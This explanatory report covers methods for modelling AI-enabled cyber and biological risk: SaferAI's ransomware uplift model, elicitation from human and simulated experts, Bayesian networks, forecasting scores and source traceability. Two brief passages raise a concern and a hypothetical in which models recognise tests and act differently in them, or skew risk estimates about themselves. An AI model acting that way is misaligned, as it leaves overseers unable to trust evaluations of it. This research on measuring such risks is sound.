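(The team rounded the damage to $0.8 million and got $102 million.) As a check, they calculated that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs. That seems plausible, but several quite different sets of numbers would pass the same check.

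### Asking experts about AI

Next, the team estimated how AI changes each quantity by tying it to a benchmark. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Experts considered a particular benchmark task and answered questions such as how likely attackers would be to break in if they had an AI system that could solve that task and every easier one. Because the questions are hypothetical, experts can answer them for AI systems that don't exist yet.

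Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining numerical judgments like these. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert first answered alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. Asking for the range and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and answered again alone. This second private round lets experts revise their estimates without having to agree with the most senior participant.

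Each expert had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario, with a range and reasons for each, a process that takes weeks or months. To save effort, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time. Even so, the human experts covered only the ransomware scenario described above.

The team also used simulated experts for all nine scenarios. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional roles, such as malware specialist and threat analyst, and asked for estimates in each role. The AI-assisted figures below are the most likely values from these simulated experts. The middle column is for AI as capable as the best of October 2025, and the last is for AI that can solve the hardest tasks the team used.

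| Quantity | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Breaking in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four easier steps combined, held constant | 59% | 59% | 59% |
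| Whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Damage per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |

The simulated experts' ransom figures make sense only as amounts per payment, so the last row multiplies them by the share of victims who pay and then adds the recovery cost.

If each gang still makes 200 attempts a year, the yearly damage is about $104 million without AI, $230 million with the AI of October 2025 and $450 million in the last column. These totals only illustrate the arithmetic, because in the full model the number of attempts can also change. In the middle column, small improvements at five steps multiply to raise the chance of success by more than 60 per cent, which is a bigger change than the increase in the number of gangs or in the damage per attack.

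### From ranges to a total

Multiplying the most likely values ignores the uncertainty that the experts reported. SaferAI therefore works with three-point estimates, which give a most likely value and a lower and upper limit, and fits a curve to each one. For counts and sums of money, it uses a PERT distribution, whose average is

$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

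Suppose the number of gangs is most likely ten but could be from one to 55. The weighted average, which counts the most likely value four times, is (1 + 4 × 10 + 55)/6, or 16. When a range extends much further above the most likely value than below it, as it often does for costs and numbers of attackers, multiplying the most likely values gives a total that is too low.

The team combined the curves with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly draws a value for each quantity, choosing more likely values more often, and multiplies the values to get one possible total. It repeats this many times (100,000 in the ransomware scenario). An analyst can then find the average total, or the level that only one total in 20 exceeds.

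In each draw, the computer takes all the values from one expert. An expert who thinks AI will help gangs break in probably also thinks it will help them spread through the network. Mixing one expert's high estimate with another's low one would cancel out much of their disagreement and make the total look more certain than it is.

### Human and simulated experts

The nine human experts disagreed far more about the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of each step succeeding. Some disagreements were more about people than technology, so a better hacking benchmark wouldn't settle them. One argument against an increase in gangs was that the main barrier to entry is being accepted by an established criminal group, not technical skill. LockBit, once the largest gang, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could reuse old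 ransomware and work alone. On the number of attempts, some experts argued that AI would save gangs time, while others replied that more attacks would attract more police attention.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as they arguably should when equally informed people disagree with them. The correlation between distance from the group and width of range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated that a quantity would be a third of its value without AI, and may have overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

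The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step succeeds were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of counts and costs were up to 70 per cent lower. The gap grew because the model multiplies these numbers. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of AI's effect on total damage were more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Both groups might be wrong, since nobody knows the true figures.

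The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is little reassurance, because five roles played by one language model may all make the same mistake. Averaging helped in the experiment with the four tribes partly because the analysts made different mistakes. The simulated experts' estimates also sometimes fell as the AI system became more capable, as the chance of running malicious code does in the table, even though the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

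Strangely, the simulated experts' estimates also led to a lower total risk with the AI of October 2025 than with no AI at all in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates. If the range for the number of gangs shrinks from 1–55 to 5–20 while the most likely value stays at ten, the average falls from 16 to about 11, and the risk drops by a third.

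A cybersecurity expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values. In a small test of this kind of review, SaferAI falsified three of 12 probabilities, and one reviewer caught all three. That is encouraging, but a planted error is easier to notice than a set of estimates that are all somewhat too low.

Murray and colleagues "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making", but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which defences to improve first. Comparisons between scenarios still need care, because eight of the nine rely entirely on simulated experts to estimate AI's effect. The model is more reliable within a single scenario, where it shows which steps matter most and which estimates people disagree about.

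### Where the totals can go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps is accurate only if the analyst accounts for the links between them. Suppose two steps in an attack each succeed 30 per cent of the time. Both succeed 9 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Treating linked steps as independent can therefore make an attack look less than a third as likely as it is.

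SaferAI deals with this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. That is the right question, but it is hard to answer. The figures without AI also come from surveys of different companies, and few of those surveys recorded which steps had already succeeded. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on the 22-expert workshop, note that most current models treat quantities as independent. They think this is rarely justified, because an AI system good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating every link takes a lot of work, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45.

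Workshop participants also suggested that totals from such models may be lower bounds, since every scenario that the analysts omit would add to the risk. A lower bound can show that a danger is serious, but not that a system is safe. Some simplifications in SaferAI's model raise its totals instead, because it assumes that attackers can get round every safeguard on the AI system and that defenders don't use AI or otherwise respond. Its totals could therefore be too high for the attacks it covers and too low for cybercrime as a whole.

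The method requires a single difficulty level up to which an AI system can solve a benchmark's tasks, but systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. In the study, the best system on BountyBench solved five tasks, which the team had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. To convert this into a single level, they added the ranks to get 113 and found the longest run of ranks starting from 1 whose sum did not exceed 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

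Neither benchmark fits every step. The team used Cybench's code-breaking puzzles as a guide to ransom negotiations because it had nothing closer. Several experts found it hard to say what skill at the puzzles implied about skill at negotiating.

Cybench has also become too easy for the leading models. GPT-4o solved 12.5 per cent of it in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55 per cent in autumn 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic was saying that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its cybersecurity tests, including Cybench. Any quantity tied to Cybench therefore stays at its top setting however much the models improve. BountyBench was far from saturated, with a best score of 12.5 per cent in the study, but its public ranking didn't yet include the newest models. Anyone updating the study would need harder tests and new expert estimates for them.

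### Bayesian networks

Bayesian networks are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that show how each variable depends on the ones pointing to it. SaferAI draws its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but with only enough detail to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed networks that analysts would update as evidence arrives.

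The thresholds in AI companies' safety policies often depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few companies have used numbers. Magic, which develops coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework counted a model as high-risk if it more than doubled attackers' productivity, but the company later removed that figure. With a network, a company could instead set a limit on the probability of a defined harm and track how close it was to that limit.

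A small invented example shows how a network handles linked steps. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a new model can write phishing messages as well as an expert. If it can, 60 per cent of its messages get past a hospital's spam filter, and staff click on 30 per cent of those they receive. If it can't, the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. The chance that a message gets through and someone clicks is

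$$0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 8.4\%$$

An analyst who instead averaged each step separately would get 36 per cent for the filter and 18 per cent for the click, which multiply to only 6.5 per cent. The network gives the higher figure because it records that both steps depend on the quality of the writing.

An analyst can update the same network with evidence about either the model's writing ability or the outcome. If a red team establishes that the model writes like an expert, the probability of a click rises from 8.4 to 18 per cent. If the analyst instead learns that a message got through and someone clicked, the probability that the model writes like an expert rises from 40 to about 86 per cent, by Bayes' rule.

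Networks can also combine opinion with data. Analysts can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observations, using a larger number when the expert is more confident. For example, they might count an estimate of 20 per cent as two successes in ten attacks. If investigators then record 30 successes in 90 real attacks, the combined estimate is 32 in 100. The expert's estimate has less effect on the result as more real attacks are recorded.

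These networks also have drawbacks. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three others needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network can't contain loops, which makes it hard to model attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. It also needs ongoing maintenance. Jackson and colleagues add that security companies' reports, a natural source of data, may exaggerate a threat such as phishing to sell products.

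Engineers have used Bayesian networks to analyse ship collisions and chain-reaction accidents in chemical plants, where serious accidents are also rare. But ships and chemical plants change slowly, while an AI risk network could be out of date within months. SaferAI's simpler chain is easier to fill in and criticise than a network. A network is worth the extra work mainly when several steps share a cause or when useful evidence arrives regularly.

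### Testing a model of events that haven't happened

Nobody can test a model of AI-assisted catastrophes against past events, the way insurers can test a flood model against past floods, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the model. Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop didn't resolve this problem, though participants suggested several partial tests.

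One way to test a model is sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change an input and see how much the result moves. If doubling the number of gangs reverses the advice, that number deserves more research, while errors in inputs that hardly affect the result matter less. Analysts can also check whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the estimates. A model can pass both tests and still be wrong, but failing them shows that its results depend on who supplied the estimates.

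Uplift experiments with volunteers (see the first section) can test individual parts of a scenario. If 30 per cent of novice hackers break into a practice network with an AI model and 20 per cent without one, analysts can compare that ratio with the experts' estimates for the same step. Such an experiment wouldn't test estimates of how many criminals would try, and no one can run one on a state's best hackers.

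The workshop paper also recommends building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage, but if faster security updates prevent more of it than staff training in both, that may be all an official needs to know. Matching results are weaker evidence if the models share inputs. Two teams that both rely on Cybench and consult the same few experts could easily make the same error.

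Simulated experts raise a further difficulty, because the models that estimate the risk are closely related to the models being assessed. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable systems might detect the purpose of the estimates and skew them. A simpler problem is that a language model's training data may contain little about the model's own effect on crime, since most of that data predates the model. Humans still need to check such estimates against evidence from outside the model.

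Finally, participants wanted a written list of every assumption behind a model, with the evidence for each. That way, a new kind of attack or a much more capable AI system could prompt a review of the assumptions it affects. Reviews on fixed dates could come too late when AI is improving quickly and waste effort when little has changed.

### How well people forecast AI

Forecasters can at least find out how good they are on questions that have answers. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

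$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Over many questions, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

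The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, has since scored some of its shorter-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the results AI systems had achieved by mid-2025.

| Result that AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
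|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters by more. A forecast of 2.3 per cent for the Olympiad has a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible. The four questions are a small and closely related sample, so they don't show that experts are better forecasters in general. Across all the questions settled by then, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions also didn't predict whether someone thought AI was likely to cause a catastrophe, so the results don't show which view of that risk is right.

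The institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) is closer to SaferAI's work because it estimates how a test result would change a risk. The typical expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if an AI system matched a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a further test showed that a model released in April 2025 already had.

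The experts were wrong by at least five years about when AI would reach that level, and it is still unknown whether reaching it makes an epidemic five times as likely. SaferAI's method largely avoids errors of timing, because analysts can enter the latest test scores instead of predicting them. But it depends entirely on judgments about how much a given level of capability raises the risk.

Scoring is also poor at distinguishing good forecasts from bad ones when events are very rare. Suppose an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. Someone who always says 1 per cent has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and someone who always says it is impossible has an expected score of 0.0100. It would take a very large number of forecasts to tell them apart, although the difference between a 1 per cent risk and no risk could decide whether a government pays for a safeguard.

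The RAND proposal by Stebbins and colleagues to combine forecasting with structured techniques would therefore help most with the parts of a risk model that can be checked against results. In the ransomware scenario, forecasters could predict next year's number of active gangs, the share of victims who pay and the average cost of recovery, and find out within months how well they did. Analysts could then give more weight to the forecasters with the best scores and correct the inputs that turned out wrong. For an engineered epidemic, they could score forecasts of AI test results and of how many laboratories screen their orders for dangerous DNA, but probably not the estimate of the epidemic itself.

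## Tracing conclusions to their sources

A risk model like SaferAI's contains dozens of estimates, and its total doesn't show where they came from. Traceability means that a reader can follow each conclusion back through its inferences to identified sources or named judgments. This can expose mistakes, though it doesn't make weak evidence any stronger.

Analysts can record four links: which document a claim comes from, where that document got the information, how the evidence led to the conclusion (including any assumptions), and who made each estimate. An ordinary reference list covers only the first.

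### Following "twice as fast" back to its origin

METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed soon appeared in newspapers, blogs and other people's forecasts. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), a version of an Associated Press story, reports in its summary that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

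That claim comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR's wording was narrower. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was "likely" improving on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. The news summary dropped the "likely" and the restriction to well-specified tasks, and replaced the 19-month period with "a year ago".

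METR's figure is itself based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic supplied the scores, including those of models it hadn't released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to those models. Although METR is the original source of the estimate, much of the data behind it came from Anthropic.

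Most of the uncertainty lies in the step from evidence to inference. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR also used evidence that Anthropic didn't let it publish, so outsiders can't fully retrace the step from these numbers to "around twice".

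A figure can have a reliable source and still not support the conclusion drawn from it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A reader could trace that number to the staff who gave it and still be wrong to conclude that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may have to wait weeks for the training run.

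Finally, the estimate is the judgment of particular people. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed on "about twice". The claim that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration is the team's subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. If speed-ups multiply, AI's share of a doubling is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74. This is close to the factor of 1.7 in the AI Futures Project's revised timelines, which depends heavily on the 80 per cent judgment even though it may look like a calculation.

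### Sourcing rules for American intelligence

American intelligence agencies have written rules for most of these links. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, issued the two main directives. One of them, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), requires a citation whenever a specific judgment depends on a source. Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, so an analyst writing about Anthropic would cite METR rather than the Associated Press.

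Analysts must also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its age, its access to the facts, its possible bias or the chance that someone is using it to deceive. The directive strongly encourages an overall summary of the sources, which should name the most important ones and identify those that meaningfully support or contradict each other. Background reading goes in a separate list, so a long bibliography can't make a judgment look better supported than it is. The agency must keep a record, for at least a year, of any source that could vanish, such as a web page or a telephone call.

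ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, or ICD 203, deals more with inference. Its nine standards for analytic tradecraft require analysts, among other things, to keep information separate from their assumptions and judgments, explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong, and tell readers when a judgment has changed since the last report. The directive also assigns probability ranges to words that express likelihood, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. Analysts may not put a level of confidence and a likelihood in the same sentence, because confidence describes the basis for a judgment and likelihood describes the event.

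These directives predate today's language models. Pangea Research reports that a later standard, ICS 206-01, covers open sources such as social media posts and requires analysts to document their use of AI tools.

People don't apply such standards very consistently. In a 2019 study, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had 15 raters use criteria based on ICD 203 to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Even after training, individual raters' scores were unreliable, though averages across several raters were much more reliable. The researchers recommended at least three raters per report. An agency with a single reviewer for each report could easily reward the wrong analysts. The study didn't test whether reports that meet the standards are more accurate, which matters more to the people who use the reports.

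### Grading the source and the information

The Admiralty code grades the source with a letter and the information with a number, which separates two judgments that people tend to merge. British naval intelligence introduced the code around the start of the Second World War, and NATO forces still use a version of it.

| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: always trustworthy | 1: other sources confirm it |
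| B: trustworthy most of the time | 2: likely to be true |
| C: trustworthy fairly often | 3: may be true |
| D: often wrong | 4: open to doubt |
| E: not to be trusted | 5: unlikely to be true |
| F: too little known to grade | 6: too little known to grade |

If a usually reliable security company passes on a doubtful rumour about a new AI tool, the report gets B4. If a known liar makes a claim and two other sources have confirmed it, the claim gets E1.

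In practice, people often merge the questions. Baker, McKendry and Mace examined ratings from an American army exercise in 1968 and found that the great majority paired matching grades, such as B with 2. Some agreement is natural, since reliable sources tend to give true information, but a second grade that nearly always matches the first adds little.

The code is useful because its two grades can differ, but people find it hardest to interpret when they differ widely. David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments, with 25 and 27 professional analysts, in which they showed participants every combination of grades and asked how probable it was that the information was accurate. The further apart the two grades were, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistent each analyst was when the same combination came up again. A report rated B4 may therefore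 mean quite different things to its writer and its reader.

Analysts usually base the credibility grade partly on how well a report fits what they already believe, so a true but surprising report can get a poor grade. Using that grade as a reason to doubt the report then counts the old belief twice. A likelihood ratio would avoid this because it leaves the old belief out, but the code doesn't supply one. An analyst who wants to update a probability has to estimate the ratio separately.

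### Open judgments and safety cases

Estimates from experts need a different kind of record, because there may be no document behind them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed a widely used method for combining expert judgments, argued in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty* that competent reviewers should be able to see all the data, including experts' names and assessments, and reproduce the results. He called this scrutability. In practice, researchers often publish the names and the estimates but show only reviewers which expert gave which estimate. This protects experts whose employers might dislike their answers.

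Linking each estimate to the expert who made it can reveal patterns that averages hide. In SaferAI's study, one expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, which a table of only the group's averages would not have shown.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and aircraft. The main claim is at the top, the claims it depends on are below it, and the evidence is at the bottom, so readers can trace the main claim back to its evidence.

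Suppose an AI company claims that a model can't help a novice make a pathogen. That claim might depend on three others: the model fails a test of laboratory problem-solving, the testers drew out its full ability, and nobody can cheaply retrain it to do better. If researchers then find that the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, a reviewer can see at once that the second supporting claim has failed and that the test score, though still correct, no longer supports the conclusion.

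Wisakanto and colleagues complain that AI safety assessments often have no systematic list of assumptions, so nobody can check how far their claims extend. A company has to write that list when it makes a safety case, but it can do so without thinking hard. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Hardly anyone objected that they had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open.

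### Marking what is sourced and what is inferred

For each risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues give the source document, a quotation and the page number, alongside their own classification. A reader who thinks a risk is in the wrong domain can check the original words.

The repository generally shows only that a document describes a risk, not whether the document's author had evidence or was repeating someone else. Ten entries on the same danger might come from ten separate investigations or from ten people who had read the same paper, and the quotations alone don't show which.

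*TRACE* (Beyer, 2026) describes a method of threat modelling with stricter rules about evidence. The method is unrelated to the reasoning technique of the same name that Stromer-Galley and colleagues tested. Beyer developed it at Oak Security, which mainly audits blockchain systems. Analysts model threat actors, roles, assets, critical invariants and edges. An invariant is something that must stay true, such as "no one person can delete the backups". An edge is a place where data, money or control passes between parties.

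Every item in the model must link to a source or carry the label "inferred". Threats link to items in the model, and recommendations link to threats. If analysts can't trace a claim, they remove it, reword it as an assumption or list it as an open question.

| Item | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An outside contractor can restore or delete the backups | Role | Contract, page 12 |
| No one person can delete the backups | Invariant | Hospital's security policy |
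| The contractor requires two people to approve a deletion | Assumption | Inferred, as nobody supplied the procedure |
| Two of the contractor's staff conspire to delete the backups | Threat | The three items above |

The label matters because the threat depends on whether the contractor requires a second approval. If it doesn't, one dishonest employee is enough, and the hospital has a much more serious problem. A reviewer can see that a phone call to the contractor would settle the question.

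A senior reviewer has to approve the work at several points, starting with the scope and the model, before analysts build on it. Beyer lets language models suggest items and draft possible attacks, but never lets them set the final severity of a threat. Beyer treats their output as unproven until a person has reviewed it.

Beyer acknowledges that the method rests on professional practice and that nobody has tested it in a controlled study. Reviewers may trust the AI's suggestions too readily, and different analysts may still rate the same threat differently. Labelling something "inferred" makes it easy to find, but a model made mostly of inferences can look as tidy as one made of facts.

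### Errors, disagreements and failed sources

A detailed record makes errors easier to find. Murray and colleagues published the working behind their ransomware model, so readers can spot its two conflicting success rates, which they could not have found from the final total alone.

Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that advanced economies with public debt above 90 per cent of national income had shrunk by 0.1 per cent a year on average. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce this result until they sent him their spreadsheet, where he found that a formula had left out five countries. He and his co-authors calculated average growth of 2.2 per cent instead. The spreadsheet also showed contested choices about which years to include and how to weight countries, which accounted for most of the difference.

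Records also help people identify what they disagree about. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, although METR accepted the conclusion based on other evidence. It objected to a survey of Anthropic's staff, citing the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. These specific objections are more useful than general doubt because Anthropic could respond by running a better survey.

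The third benefit is that analysts can revise their conclusions when a source fails. American agencies learned this from a mistake before the Iraq war. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice that an Iraqi defector had fabricated information about mobile biological weapons laboratories. But it didn't withdraw his reports, and his claims still appeared that October in the main official assessment of Iraq's weapons. Analysts could have found every affected passage in minutes if they'd had a record of which judgments depended on which source.

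Someone still has to check the listed sources. Scientific papers list their references, but authors often cite papers that journals have already retracted. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited retracted work after its retraction. Only 722, about 5 per cent, mentioned the retraction. Software could fix much of this by alerting authors to retractions, but only if it can read the links between papers and their sources.

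### Does a record improve judgment?

These cases show that records can help, but not how often. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which some teams assess an AI risk with full source records, others assess it without them, and researchers compare their error counts.

The closest evidence comes from research on accountability. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people who expected to justify how they reached their judgments were better calibrated than people who expected to answer only for the results. This suggests that analysts may think more carefully if they know someone will inspect their reasoning.

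A larger study complicates that conclusion. Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who weren't. But accountability for results improved accuracy more than accountability for process, and the gap grew over time. Forecasters accountable for their process were better at sharing useful knowledge. Combining the two kinds of accountability kept some of each advantage.

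The experiments offer only indirect support for traceability in AI risk analysis. The tournament questions had answers within months, but analysts of engineered pandemics can't be judged on results in this way, so it may only be possible to hold them accountable for their process. The forecasters also had to explain their thinking, which isn't the same as linking every claim to a source.

Weak evidence from psychology links sharing data with fewer errors. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2011) requested the data behind 49 papers and found that apparent statistical errors were more common in papers whose authors didn't share. Careful researchers may be more willing to share, so the study doesn't show that requiring data sharing would have prevented the errors.

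A record may also describe the reasoning inaccurately, as some analysts' ACH tables did in the experiment with the four tribes. Requiring more paperwork could make this worse if analysts reach a conclusion first and fill in the links afterwards.

### One source counted three times

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a gang has used an AI agent to attack a hospital. Three news reports then state that it has. Each would be four times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. The initial odds are 1 to 9, and if the reports are independent, the new odds are

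$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = \frac{64}{9}$$

which is a probability of 88 per cent. If all three reporters repeat the same security company's blog post, the second and third reports add nothing. The odds are then 4 to 9, and the probability is 31 per cent.

An analyst who doesn't know whether the reports are independent might settle for a figure halfway between the two, about 60 per cent. That is too high. Say a report appears 80 per cent of the time when such a claim is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. Three independent reporters would all be wrong together only 0.8 per cent of the time, but three reporters copying one false post would be wrong together 20 per cent of the time. If copying and independence were equally likely beforehand, the likelihood ratio for the three reports is

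$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.512 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.008 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 6.3$$

and the probability is only about 41 per cent. (The 0.512 is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8.) Even a moderate suspicion of copying removes most of the value of agreement, so it is often worth an hour's work to find out where each report came from.

If the analyst traces all three reports to the blog post, the probability falls from 41 to 31 per cent. This doesn't show whether the company was right, and a fourth report that cites the other three wouldn't change the figure. To learn more, the analyst needs independent evidence, such as the hospital's network logs.

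The Associated Press, several bloggers and the AI Futures Project have repeated or built on METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving twice as fast, but together they provide little more evidence than METR alone. Anthropic's statement that it broadly agrees is stronger evidence because Anthropic has seen the underlying data. But METR relied on the same data, so an error in it could have misled both.

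### How citations distort evidence

Scientists can turn a weak claim into an accepted fact just by citing each other. Steven Greenberg, a neurologist, showed how this happens in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). He examined the claim that the muscles of people with a rare muscle disease produce beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. He found 242 papers that addressed the claim and traced all 675 citations between them that concerned it.

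Ten papers contained the main early data. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94 per cent of the citations to these ten papers. Authors also cited reviews and other papers that contained no data on the question, which made the support look much broader than it was. Some authors cited an earlier paper's hypothesis as fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in applications for public research grants.

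Almost every statement in this literature had a reference, so checking that each claim had a source would not have revealed the problem. Greenberg found it only by following the citations back to the data and looking for uncited papers. He studied one claim in one field, and chose it because he already suspected a problem, so his figures don't show how common such distortion is.

Simple misquotation is easier to measure. Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that compared statements in medical papers with the sources cited for them. About 17 per cent of the statements misrepresented the source, and about half of those errors were serious. The rate had not clearly improved over the decades. Their 2015 review put the overall rate at about 25 per cent, so the figure depends on which studies a review includes and what it counts as an error. People made all of these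 errors, though language models also misstate sources.

Errors accumulate when people cite a source through someone else. If 17 per cent of citations misrepresent their source and nobody corrects them, the chance that a claim survives three steps intact is

$$0.83^3 \approx 57\%$$

If each step in a citation chain has an independent 8 per cent chance of introducing a serious error, a claim has about a 78 per cent chance of passing through three steps without one. The ODNI's rule to cite the most original source removes the intermediate steps.

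Many authors probably don't open the papers they cite. Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury (2003) found 196 misprinted citations of a famous physics paper but only 45 different misprints, which suggests that most of these authors had copied the reference from someone else's list. They estimated that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it, which is probably too low because someone can read a paper and still copy the reference. But the repeated misprints do show copying, and copied references don't provide independent support.

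### Evidence that outsiders can't see

A company can give a complete record to one evaluator and withhold it from everyone else. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the clearest recent case. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

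METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what is missing.

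Some of the gaps affect crucial conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't see the argument for METR's conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would have let other researchers check METR's work and propose better interpretations.

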